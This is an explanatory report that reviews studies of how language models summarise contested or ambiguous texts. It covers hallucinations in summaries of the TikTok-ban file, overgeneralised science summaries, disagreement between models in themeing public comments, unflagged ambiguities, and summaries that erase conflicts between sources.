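Results were much worse in a test closer to what a reporter or parliamentary researcher might do. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. Many of the claims in such documents come from people with a stake in the outcome, including senators, government lawyers and the company.

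They wrote five prompts, from a broad request for the dominant arguments for a ban to a request for arguments in one court case with testimony, data and page numbers. They ran each prompt on samples of 10 and 100 documents and on all 300, using three tools:

- ChatGPT, with GPT-5, searched the uploaded files for relevant passages. It accepted only 100 documents per project, so it skipped the largest condition and gave 10 answers.
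- Gemini 2.5 Pro took the documents directly into its context window, about 923,000 tokens for the full set. It gave 15 answers.
- NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from a user's documents, retrieved passages and cited them. It also gave 15 answers.

One of the three researchers then checked every answer sentence by sentence. Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Gemini's errors can't be due to a failed search, because every document was in its context window.

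Hagar and colleagues report in their results section that 4 of Gemini's 10 answers and 6 of ChatGPT's 15 had errors. These counts appear to be swapped, since ChatGPT was the tool with 10 answers. Correcting them leaves the percentages unchanged but changes the total number of errors. The reported averages of 1.5 errors per flawed answer for ChatGPT, 4 for Gemini and 3 for NotebookLM give 36 errors with the corrected counts and 31 with the printed ones. The paper's statement that five "alarming" errors made up 14% of the total fits 36 but not 31.

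| Tool | Answers with an error | Errors | Errors per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 | 0.6 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 (40%) | 24 | 1.6 |
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 (13%) | 6 | 0.4 |
| All three | 12 of 40 (30%) | 36 | 0.9 |

Hagar and colleagues describe two main patterns in the errors, most of which were not invented names or numbers. In the first, the tool described a document in ways the text didn't support, for example by stating that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was meant for lawyers. The second was attribution loss. A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, and concerns that a news article had quoted from a source became the tool's own assertions. Sometimes a tool hedged with a phrase like "is seen as" but didn't say who saw it that way.

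Stating a senator's opinion as fact is the more serious of these two patterns, because it misleads the reader about what the file contains. If the article came from the *Washington Post*, "written for a general audience" is probably true, and an evaluator who allows background knowledge would accept it. Hagar and colleagues don't say how many errors belonged to each pattern, so the 30% can't be divided into harmless and harmful cases.

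The paper rates half of the errors as "moderate", meaning false but plausible. In one of the five alarming cases, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that appears nowhere in the document it cited. Several hallucinations contained fabricated quotations. The paper's conclusion that models "don't invent facts" is therefore too strong. Its main finding still stands, that models got interpretation wrong more often than names and numbers.

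One of the five prompts produced five of the ten flawed answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. It asked for the "similarities or differences" between a Supreme Court opinion and a newspaper article about the same case, and both models hallucinated on it however many documents they had. Such a comparison can lead a model to comment on who each text was written for. The rate could easily have been much higher or lower with five other prompts.

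The sample is also small, at 40 answers. Even if it were random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between NotebookLM and the other two tools about one time in seven. Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional, but they also advise newsrooms that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt, a stronger claim than these results can support.

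Another weakness is that a single annotator decided whether descriptions went beyond the text. Those decisions require judgment, and nobody else checked them. The study is better evidence of the kinds of error that occur in a contested file than of how often they occur.

### Overgeneralisation in science summaries

Scientific findings are often politically important, and a summary can distort them without changing any numbers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Of these summaries, 4,300 covered abstracts from science and medical journals, and 600 covered full-length clinical articles.

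They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

- Dropping the quantity: a finding about a particular number or share of people becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- Moving from past to present tense: in an example from Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, "The treatment was effective in this study" becomes "The treatment is effective".
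- Turning a finding into advice: a report that patients benefited from a therapy becomes a recommendation to use it.

The first of these was the most common. The third would be especially misleading in a policy document, because it attributes to researchers a recommendation they may have deliberately avoided.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured faithfulness, so they faulted a summary only if it went further than its source. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already made a broad claim. Only 20% of the 100 medical abstracts did, so the models had more opportunity to exaggerate when summarizing them.

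Six of the ten models produced broad conclusions significantly more often than the originals did. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not. Llama 3.3 70B and ChatGPT-4o did worse than the older Llama and GPT models, and Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to be less accurate in this respect. However, ChatGPT-4.5, which came out after ChatGPT-4o, stayed much closer to the originals.

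Asking for accuracy made the problem worse. Peters and Chin-Yee tried a plain request for a summary, a request to work through the problem step by step, and an explicit instruction to avoid inaccuracies. The table shows the percentage of texts with at least one broad conclusion:

| Model and texts | Original abstracts | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 200 abstracts | 54 | 61 | 59 | 69.5 |
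| GPT-4 Turbo, 200 abstracts | 54 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 75.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 100 medical abstracts | 20 | 65 | 75 | 80 |

A user who asks for accuracy presumably wants the limits of a finding kept, but the prompt didn't mention them. According to Utrecht University, Peters and Chin-Yee recommend more specific prompts that require indirect, past-tense reporting. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, also helped, but most people can't change it in an ordinary chat app.

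The study's best-known result is that models were nearly five times as likely as human experts to generalise broadly. The experts had summarised the same 100 articles for NEJM Journal Watch, which covers medical research. Their summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. This helps to answer the objection that broad conclusions such as "the treatment is effective" are simply how people write summaries.

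But "nearly five times as likely" refers to odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and when an event is common, a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of probabilities. With the plain request, 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20% of the abstracts. That is 3.25 times as often, but the odds rose more than sevenfold, from 0.25 to 1.86. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did, or about 1.7 times as often.

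The comparison with experts also left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts. All 600 summaries of full articles came from versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, and newer models have since replaced all ten. The figures therefore describe only those models, but it is still useful to check any summary of research for the three kinds of change.

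### Two older tests

Two tests from 2024 used models that are long out of date, and neither measured errors in the same way as the studies above. In the first, Amazon Web Services ran a trial for the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). Meta's Llama 2 70B and ASIC staff each summarised the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers who didn't know which summaries were which gave the human ones 81% of the available points and the model's 47%. The points were for qualities such as coherence and picking up references to ASIC and to regulation, so the scores don't measure how much of the text was false.

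In the second, Belém and colleagues gave models several documents at once and asked for the main points about a given topic. *From Single to Multi* reports that on average up to 75% of the content in a summary was hallucinated. However, many of the failures were points that were too general or ignored the instructions, which most readers wouldn't call inventions. A result closer to fabrication in the ordinary sense is that GPT-4o still wrote a summary 44% of the time when the documents contained nothing about the topic.

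### Counting sentences, summaries or answers

The longer a summary is, the more the error rate per summary exceeds the error rate per sentence. Suppose each sentence has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent. A summary of *n* sentences then contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 2% of sentences are wrong and the summary has 20 sentences, this probability is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%.

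| Sentences in the summary | 0.3% of sentences wrong | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 6% | 33% | 64% |
| 50 | 14% | 64% | 92% |

Summary length may also help explain Vectara's finding that hallucination rates rise with the length of the article. Summaries can be up to a fifth as long as the original, so longer articles allow longer summaries, which have more sentences that can contain errors. The rate per summary could therefore rise even if every sentence were equally likely to contain an error.

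Length can't explain everything, though. On Vectara's short articles, GPT-5 on its high setting wrote summaries of about 96 words, and 1.4% of them contained an error. If each summary had about five sentences, roughly 0.3% of the sentences were wrong, and at the same rate a 20-sentence answer would contain an error about 6% of the time. ChatGPT, running a version of GPT-5, had errors in 40% of its answers about TikTok. Most of that difference must come from the documents, the questions and the grading, or from chance, since there were only ten answers.

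The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster. The 40 answers about TikTok contained 36 errors. If these had fallen at random, about 59% of the answers would have had at least one, but only 30% did, because the flawed answers averaged three errors each. Google's AI Overviews averaged about 13 claims each, and 11% of all claims lacked support. If those errors had been independent, about 78% of overviews would have had at least one unsupported claim, but only 58% did. Some of that difference comes from variation in the length of the overviews.

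Because errors cluster, the tools can compare differently depending on whether one counts flawed answers or individual errors. In the TikTok study, 40% of answers from both ChatGPT and Gemini were flawed, but Gemini made 1.6 errors per answer and ChatGPT made 0.6. NotebookLM did better than ChatGPT by a factor of three when counting flawed answers, but only 1.5 when counting errors.

Of the errors Hagar and colleagues counted, 64% were moderate (50%) or alarming (14%). They describe this figure as the share of responses with hallucinations that introduced factual inaccuracies or tangents, but it is a share of errors. Their data don't show how many of the 12 flawed answers contained a serious error.

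The error rate per summary is more useful to someone who will read a single summary and act on it. An editor who plans to check every sentence needs the rate per sentence, which gives a better idea of how much there will be to correct. Because errors cluster, an editor who finds one in a summary also has good reason to suspect the rest of it.

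## What do models do with a text that has several reasonable readings?

Language models usually pick one reading of an ambiguous text and present it as the text's meaning. If a summary of the invented committee report gives 1 June as the ministry's deadline, it may well be right, but its reader won't learn that the report has another reasonable reading. Unlike contradictions between sources, this problem can arise within a single sentence.

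*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines the failure, "ambiguity collapse", as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what the term should mean. The definition covers vague words like "tall", which has no sharp boundary, and words with several distinct meanings, such as "harmful". In one of the paper's examples, an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023 it used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand, so ChatGPT in effect decided what the phrase covered.

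People also settle ambiguities all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that a model must often choose one reading to be useful. They worry more about models because one system's tendencies affect a huge number of questions, and because readers tend to take its answer as final. A court or agency that interprets a term also has to give reasons, and people can appeal its decision. The paper doesn't measure how often ambiguity collapse happens.

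### Four models and 1,260 public comments

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, the public can comment on it. The comments and the agency's responses form the record that must support the final rule. Agencies have begun to sort these comments with language models. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the result depends on the model, using 1,260 comments on a Department of Agriculture rule about the foods that shops must stock to accept SNAP, the main US food-assistance benefit. The rule affected about 260,000 retailers and 47 million recipients.

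The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium. In the first experiment, each model decided whether a comment supported or opposed the rule and named its main argument in one or two words of its own. Najera and colleagues repeated this with five versions of the prompt. They grouped similar labels into themes and counted the theme a model chose most often as its vote. In the second, each model had to choose from 17 arguments that nutrition researchers had drawn up for the same comments, and did the task ten times.

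The models agreed with human labels on support or opposition 91–96% of the time, but they agreed with each other much less about themes:

| Result for a comment | Models' own labels | Experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| All four models chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| The models split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| The models chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| The models disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

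With the experts' list, Gemini matched the human theme labels 70% of the time, GPT-5.4 63%, Llama 55% and Mistral 41%. Mistral had been the most accurate model on support and opposition in the first experiment, so an agency that chose its model by that test would have picked the one that did worst on themes.

One comment came from a convenience store worker who opposed the rule. The worker wrote that the store already stocked more fresh and healthy food than before, but also had to serve customers who don't use SNAP. Requiring a fixed number of units of each product would leave perishable food to spoil. Four models and a human annotator labelled the comment, then had a chance to revise their labels after seeing others:

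| Reader | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Small store burden | Same theme |
| Gemini | Inventory waste | Same theme |
| Llama | Small business impact | Practicality concerns |
| Mistral | Small business impact | Inventory requirements |
| Human annotator | Rules will restrict convenience stores' ability to operate | Unworkable requirements for convenience stores |

All of these labels are reasonable, but they could lead an official to different remedies. "Inventory waste" suggests lower stocking requirements for food that spoils, while "small business impact" suggests an exemption for small shops. None of them reflects that the store was already selling more healthy food.

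### How much of the disagreement is real?

The 78.3% figure probably overstates the disagreement, because models that choose their own labels can word the same idea differently. For one comment that the study counts as having four distinct themes, the labels included "Reduced Access" from Gemini, "Access Loss" from GPT-5.4, "Access Concerns" from Llama and "Food Access" from Mistral. Most officials would file all four under one heading. Najera and colleagues grouped labels by meaning to reduce this problem, but the example suggests that it remained.

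Form letters may also distort the percentages. Of the 1,260 comments, 475 were near-copies of one of nine campaign letters, and each copy is counted separately. If the models read one of these letters differently from each other, its copies could add dozens of disagreements.

Using the experts' list avoids the problem of wording, but the models still chose two or more themes for 61% of comments. Some of these splits are probably minor, because the list has overlapping entries such as "Food access" and "Access to Healthy Food". Each entry also belongs to one side of the debate, so a model that picks a theme from the wrong side gets the commenter's position wrong. This may be why disagreement about support or opposition rose slightly.

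The human labels are not a firm standard either. The accuracy figures are based on one reading of 150 comments. For the closer comparison, one person annotated 40 comments and changed 21 labels after seeing the models' suggestions, whereas GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine. If a careful reader changes about half of their own labels, a model's different choice of theme may also be a reasonable reading. It is unclear how much of the gap between Gemini's 70% accuracy and Mistral's 41% is due to error.

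Najera and colleagues argue that the choice of themes shapes what officials see in the record, and that testing a model only on support and opposition can't reveal this. They also argue that the experts' list suppresses disagreement without resolving it, since a comment with three arguments still gets only one label. They don't claim that disagreement between models shows any of them to be wrong. They would record which model gave each label and direct human readers to the comments on which models differ.

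This argument would hold even if the true rate of disagreement were far below 78%, because an official who sees only one model's themes can't tell which arguments another model would have put first. But much of the loss comes from allowing only one label per comment. An agency could avoid some of it by having one model record several arguments per comment, which would take less work than running four models.

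### Do models recognise ambiguity when asked?

The 2023 dataset AmbiEnt was an early test. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes it as a collection of sentence pairs in which linguists marked whether the first sentence entails the second. The answer can depend on how one reads an ambiguous sentence, and the dataset gives the answer for each reading. *Correct-Detect* (2025) used 62 ambiguous AmbiEnt items and 62 matching clear ones to test GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. When asked whether a sentence was ambiguous, the models recognised at most 21% of the ambiguous cases.

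In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) compiled a larger successor in Chinese, with 5,712 short sentences and phrases. Of these, 2,414 are ambiguous in the way that "saw the child with a telescope" is in English. The best of the 12 open models tested was right 63% of the time when asked to say yes or no to whether an item was ambiguous, while calling every item clear would have scored 58%. Step-by-step reasoning usually helped, although one model's reasoning showed a failure they call "premature resolution". The models were fairly small, so the results are weak evidence about the leading assistants.

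Stronger models are good at finding ambiguities when told that a text contains them. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each business task, showed the models examples of each type, and told them to find exactly three. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.1 scored 0.88, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.92 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.96. Someone who asks a model to summarize a treaty doesn't usually tell it to look for ambiguities.

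Models may also register an ambiguity without mentioning it. In *Trick or Neat* (2025), simple classifiers could reliably tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones using a model's internal activity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared models' behavior when judging a question with their behavior when answering it, using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

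When Su and Cardie asked ten models whether questions were ambiguous, most flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models were just asked the questions, they nearly always answered, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because most models also tended to call clear questions ambiguous. The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 among the newest.

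Su and Cardie also gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages improved the answers but made the models even less likely to ask for clarification, apparently because the models treated them as evidence that the question could be answered. If this happens in other grounded tasks, supplying a document could make a model less likely to point out an ambiguity.

*Ambig-DS* (2026) found a similar gap in newer models doing data analysis. In one set of ambiguous tasks, Gemini 3 Flash acknowledged the ambiguity in its working notes in 64% of runs, while GPT-5.4 Nano never did. But no model in the study told the user about its assumption in more than 4% of final answers.

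Even asking a model directly how ambiguous a text is may not produce a reliable answer. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures a policy's ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply it to specific cases. Readers judge whether the policy permits each case, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). If their average judgment is *x*, the disagreement score for that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). The score is 0 when everyone answers no or everyone answers yes, 0.64 when readers split 80–20, and 1 when they split evenly. The policy's overall score is the average across cases.

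Dong and colleagues had a politically balanced group of Americans apply 20 university speech policies to 20 real campus controversies. A model's own ratings of how ambiguous the policies were correlated only weakly with how much people disagreed. Having a model play readers with different backgrounds and judge each case in turn worked better, with a rank correlation of 0.48. That correlation is moderate and comes from a single topic, but it suggests that asking a model "Would this clause cover a student who does X?" is more useful than asking "Is this clause ambiguous?"

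### Legal wording and rephrased questions

Some judges have consulted chatbots about what legal wording means. In a US case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" work covered installing an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He reasoned that models learn from such a wide range of writing that they can usefully predict how ordinary people use language.

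*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), first published as *Not ready for the bench*, tested this idea on 138 insurance scenarios that more than 1,300 people had already judged. The researchers asked 15 models whether the policy covered each loss, wording the question in nine ways. One version asked for "yes or no", another for "no or yes", and others asked whether the model disagreed with a statement that the person was or was not covered.

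In all but nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model's verdict changed with at least one rewording. This makes it easy for a lawyer to keep rephrasing a question until the model gives the desired verdict.

But the result makes the models look more erratic than they were. Most were small, and some had no training in following instructions. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Four of the wordings produced two-thirds of the minority verdicts, and three of those four asked the model to disagree or used a negative statement. Some of these verdicts probably came from misunderstanding the question rather than from uncertainty about what "landscaping" means. Even without those four wordings, verdicts were unanimous only 33% of the time, so confusing questions can't explain all of the instability.

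Purushothama and colleagues could predict the majority human verdict from GPT-4's answers in 83% of scenarios, using the wording that worked best for GPT-4 and a cut-off adjusted to fit the human data. Always predicting "covered" would have been right in 61%.

Newer models can each answer consistently and still disagree with each other. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models judge Korean customer-support conversations against written rules. In 36 cases, the client referred only indirectly to a situation that fell under an exception, so the literal and intended readings could lead to different verdicts. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was very consistent when given the same request again, but it followed the literal reading in 78% of verdicts when the rules were in Korean and 65% when they were in English. Asking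 one model the same question repeatedly is therefore a poor way to discover that a text has another reading.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that a text is clear. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules gave no guidance, two examiners chose one interpretation and the third chose another, and both were coherent. Of 26 models, 22 graded in or near the majority's range. Anyone who relied on the models alone would probably have missed the third examiner's interpretation.

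The strongest evidence for using models comes from *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026). Arbel and Hoffman had previously argued that models could help courts interpret contracts. In their main experiment, they hid a clause in each of three real contracts and asked models, lawyers and members of the public how the hidden clause would resolve a dispute. Six recent models were right 88% of the time, lawyers 59% and members of the public 55%. The models were still right 68% of the time without seeing the contract, so a large part of their success came from knowing what contracts usually say.

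In a separate set of 145 contracts, Arbel and Hoffman asked models whether one party should win and then, in a new session, whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. On one of the original three contracts, about an order for bottles, the models correctly concluded in 84 runs that the buyer had to pay for the extra bottles. They got the price wrong in all 84 runs and chose the same wrong answer in 81 of them.

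The parties had written every hidden clause, so each one had a right answer. The experiment therefore shows how well models recover a settled meaning, and Arbel and Hoffman limit their argument to cases where the parties did not deliberately disagree. But political texts are often vague on purpose. Dong and colleagues note that ambiguity can let people who agree on a broad goal put off a dispute about the details. If a model fills such a gap with the most likely term, it reports an agreement that the parties never reached.

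*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) objects more broadly that experiments of this kind rest on faulty assumptions about both models and judging. It argues that legal interpretation needs a legitimate method as well as plausible words. Hiding a known clause partly answers this objection because it lets researchers check a prediction, but an accurate prediction doesn't establish that a court should rely on a model.

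### Asking for clarification or giving both readings

A model that detects an ambiguity can ask the user what they mean. This works well for an ambiguous request, but less well for an ambiguous document. A user can say which committee report they want summarised, but they usually don't know what the committee meant by "before 1 June". In that case, the model should report both readings.

Clarifying questions also slow the user down, particularly if the original request was clear. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) therefore argues for judging the whole exchange, including whether the model asks, what it asks, how it uses the reply and when it stops. Most models in *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) asked too few questions as conversations went on, and reasoning models did not consistently do better. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), training that rewarded models for asking about specific missing details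 improved both their questions and their answers.

A model can only raise the readings it finds. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reports that larger models tend to find more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, so one model may need clarification on a question for which another finds only one answer.

Users who keep pressing for a clear answer can make a model too certain. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models repeatedly about the same ambiguous social encounters. The models became more certain over four turns, although they had received no new evidence about what happened. The final turn's request for a clearer answer may have contributed to the increase, but models were less certain when they received that request at the start. The study didn't cover documents, but a researcher who keeps asking what a clause "really" means might get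 a similar result.

The best recent evidence on giving both readings comes from database questions. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested two Claude and two GPT-6 models on requests such as "average rental price per day". Suppose one film costs $6 to rent for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging their daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. Choices like this can have political consequences. Xu, Lin and Ma cite an influential study that found that economies shrank slightly under high public debt. With corrected data and a different method of averaging, those economies grew by 2.2% a year.

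The prompt told the models to state their assumptions and provide alternatives, but they returned both calculations in only 15–58% of the cases where they could do both. When they left one out, they could usually compute it if asked directly. Standard tests accept only one answer, so they don't penalise this omission.

Xu, Lin and Ma then had a system decide whether a request was ambiguous and, if so, answer each interpretation separately. Compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of ambiguous requests for which the system answered every interpretation by 29–63 percentage points on two sets of tests. Answers to clear requests did not become less precise. In simulated conversations, the system needed 35–41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than one that asked for clarification.

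Giving every reading would be harder for a long document. Five clauses with two possible readings each would produce 32 combinations, and a summary that listed them all would be useless. A model therefore has to judge which ambiguities matter to the reader. Mentioning one can take only half a sentence, as in "The committee wants the ministry to publish the withheld records, but it is unclear whether 1 June is the deadline."

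## Do summaries keep the disagreement between sources?

Many summaries of conflicting documents leave out the conflict, even when some source supports every sentence. Suppose one account of a battle reports 15,000 deaths and another reports 1,500. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, use these two figures for casualties to show how a summary of rival histories can go wrong. A model that has read both accounts could write any of the following:

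| Summary | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The battle killed 15,000 people." | One source supports it, but the reader never learns of the other. |
| "The battle killed about 8,250 people." | This is the average of the two figures. Neither source asserts it. |
| "The battle killed thousands." | It hides a tenfold difference and hardly fits 1,500. |
| "The battle killed between 1,500 and 15,000 people." | It turns two rival claims into one uncertain estimate. |
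| "One account reports 15,000 deaths and the other 1,500." | None, although the reader will want to know whose accounts they are. |

Only the average contains an invented number. "The battle killed 15,000 people" and "The battle killed thousands" create a false consensus without inventing anything.

Attribution can also mislead when a summary attributes only one side's claims. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025), a study of reporting on Israel and Gaza, treats "according to" before a casualty source as a phrase that can cast doubt on that source. The sentence "The battle killed 1,500 people, although the other side claims 15,000" includes both figures but presents only the lower one as fact.

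Standard checks often miss false consensus. Many split a summary into claims and accept any claim that at least one document supports. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConflictScore* that an answer can get a perfect score under this rule even if other documents contradict most of what it states.

### How often disputes go missing

In the Google test of conflicting search results described earlier, Cattan and colleagues found that the search results supported 96% of the factual sentences written by Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode. But when the sources contained conflicting opinions or research findings, only 36% of its answers set out the disagreement neutrally. The others typically gave a single viewpoint, or gave several and strongly favoured one.

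The model could write a fair answer when the prompt stated what type of conflict the sources contained, which raised the share of neutral answers to 88%. The share was 73% when the model had to identify the type itself before answering. An LLM judge graded these answers, and it matched human judgment on 89% of a sample of 100. The model is from 2025, so the exact rates are out of date.

Summaries that favour one source often favour the first one in the prompt. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each source contributed to a summary by measuring how much more probable that source made the summary's wording. It then scored the imbalance from 0 (all sources contributed equally) to 100 (only one contributed). On political and social disputes, GPT-5 scored 30 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 31, only slightly better than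 the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 37.

In Llama's summaries of these disputes, the first source made up 35% of the total contribution. With about 4.5 sources per dispute, an equal share would have been roughly 22%. Shuffling the sources didn't help, because whichever source came first then had the advantage. A well-supported summary can also be lopsided. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, scored 92.5% for faithfulness on the same disputes but 34.5 for balance.

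Sources don't always need to contribute equally to a summary, since one may contain more relevant material. Two human annotators also agreed only moderately about which summaries were balanced. But the order in which someone uploads the government's and the opposition's submissions shouldn't affect the summary, and an easy way to check whether it does is to run the request again with the order reversed.

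In a long file, a model may never compare the conflicting passages. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 numerical conflicts in the files for 11 legal due-diligence tasks by changing a figure in some documents but not others. Working as agents, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 searched and read the documents over many steps and wrote a report on the red flags in each file.

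Agents working alone read both conflicting figures in 50% of cases but flagged only 16% of the conflicts. In a second set-up, a lead agent had to divide the documents among several workers and write the report from their findings. Together, the workers read both figures in 69% of cases, but the reports flagged only 13% of the conflicts. When a worker saw only one of the figures, nothing marked it as unusual, and the worker often left it out of its findings.

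When both figures reached the lead agent, it flagged 72% of conflicts if a single worker had supplied both, but 17% if they came from different workers. Agents had the highest overall rate, 24%, when they could choose whether to delegate and could still read the documents themselves.

Nobody told these agents to look for mismatched numbers, and a report on red flags can't list every discrepancy. The test is hard for these reasons, but it resembles ordinary use, because someone who asks for a summary of an inquiry's files usually doesn't know which figures conflict.

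### Merging opinions before writing

One proposed remedy is to stop asking the model to decide what the sources collectively say while it is writing. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, split the work into three steps and tested them on film reviews:

1. Extract the opinions. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic is positive or negative about the plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. It leaves out any aspect that the review doesn't mention.
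2. Merge them by a fixed rule. With seven aspects, there are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible overall verdicts on a film. A program counts how many of the critics' individual opinions each verdict contradicts, and picks the verdict that contradicts the fewest. If several verdicts tie, it averages them.
3. Write the summary. A language model turns the merged verdict on each aspect into a sentence, such as "The script lacks depth and coherence", and then combines the sentences into a paragraph. It doesn't see the reviews.

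In symbols, let *w<sub>j</sub>* be a possible verdict on aspect *j* and *c<sub>j</sub>* a critic's opinion of it, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The program picks the *w* with the smallest total distance:

*D*(*w*) = Σ<sub>critics</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*w<sub>j</sub>* − *c<sub>j</sub>*|

The test set had 914 films from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, with an average of 94 short reviews each. Critics directly opposed one another on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films in the full dataset.

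Aghaebe and colleagues compared belief merging with two methods that leave the merging to the model. Fusion-of-N put all the reviews into one prompt and asked for a synthesis that covered the full range of opinions. QA prompting had the model answer questions about the reviews first. GPT-4.1 then graded the summaries from 0 to 10 on five criteria: coverage of opinions, keeping positive and negative views straight, clear expression of disagreement, how common each opinion was, and support in the reviews. These are the average scores for expressing disagreement:

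| Model | Fusion-of-N | QA prompting | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | not tested | 5.13 |

Belief merging made the scores much more consistent across models, which is the paper's main claim. But GPT-5 and both Qwen models already did reasonably well with Fusion-of-N. GPT-5 got worse at expressing disagreement when it wrote from merged opinions, although its scores for support and for not confusing positive and negative views went up.

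The Llama models' large gains come partly from comparison with outputs that weren't summaries. In the paper's worked example, on the film *The Words*, both Llama models responded to the Fusion-of-N prompt with code or programming instructions. Seven short sentences may be easier for a small model to handle than 94 reviews.

Some of the disagreement also disappears in the merging step. The total distance adds up the aspects separately, so the best verdict is the majority's view of each aspect. Suppose 60 critics praise a film's plot and 34 pan it. A positive verdict contradicts 34 opinions and a negative one contradicts 60, so the program picks "positive", and the summary calls the plot engaging. The model that writes the summary receives no information about the 34 critics. Aghaebe and colleagues present their method as an alternative to majority voting, but the formula in their appendix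 amounts to a majority vote on each aspect, except in a tie.

The summaries keep contrasts between aspects of a film, such as good acting and a weak script, rather than disagreements between critics. GPT-5's merged summary of *The Words* praises the performances and faults the plot without mentioning that critics differed. Its Fusion-of-N summary at least reports that critics faulted the film while some praised the acting. The GPT-4.1 judge may have counted mixed verdicts in merged summaries as disagreements between critics. Aghaebe and colleagues also read the summaries of 50 films themselves and thought merging made contested opinions clearer, especially with the Llama models.

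The rule would do even worse with the two death tolls. For every number from 1,500 to 15,000, the distances to the two reported tolls add up to 13,500, so all these numbers tie. Averaging them gives 8,250, which neither source reports. The published method handles only positive and negative opinions, and nobody has proposed using it for numbers, but the example shows that an explicit rule, like a model, can produce a false consensus.

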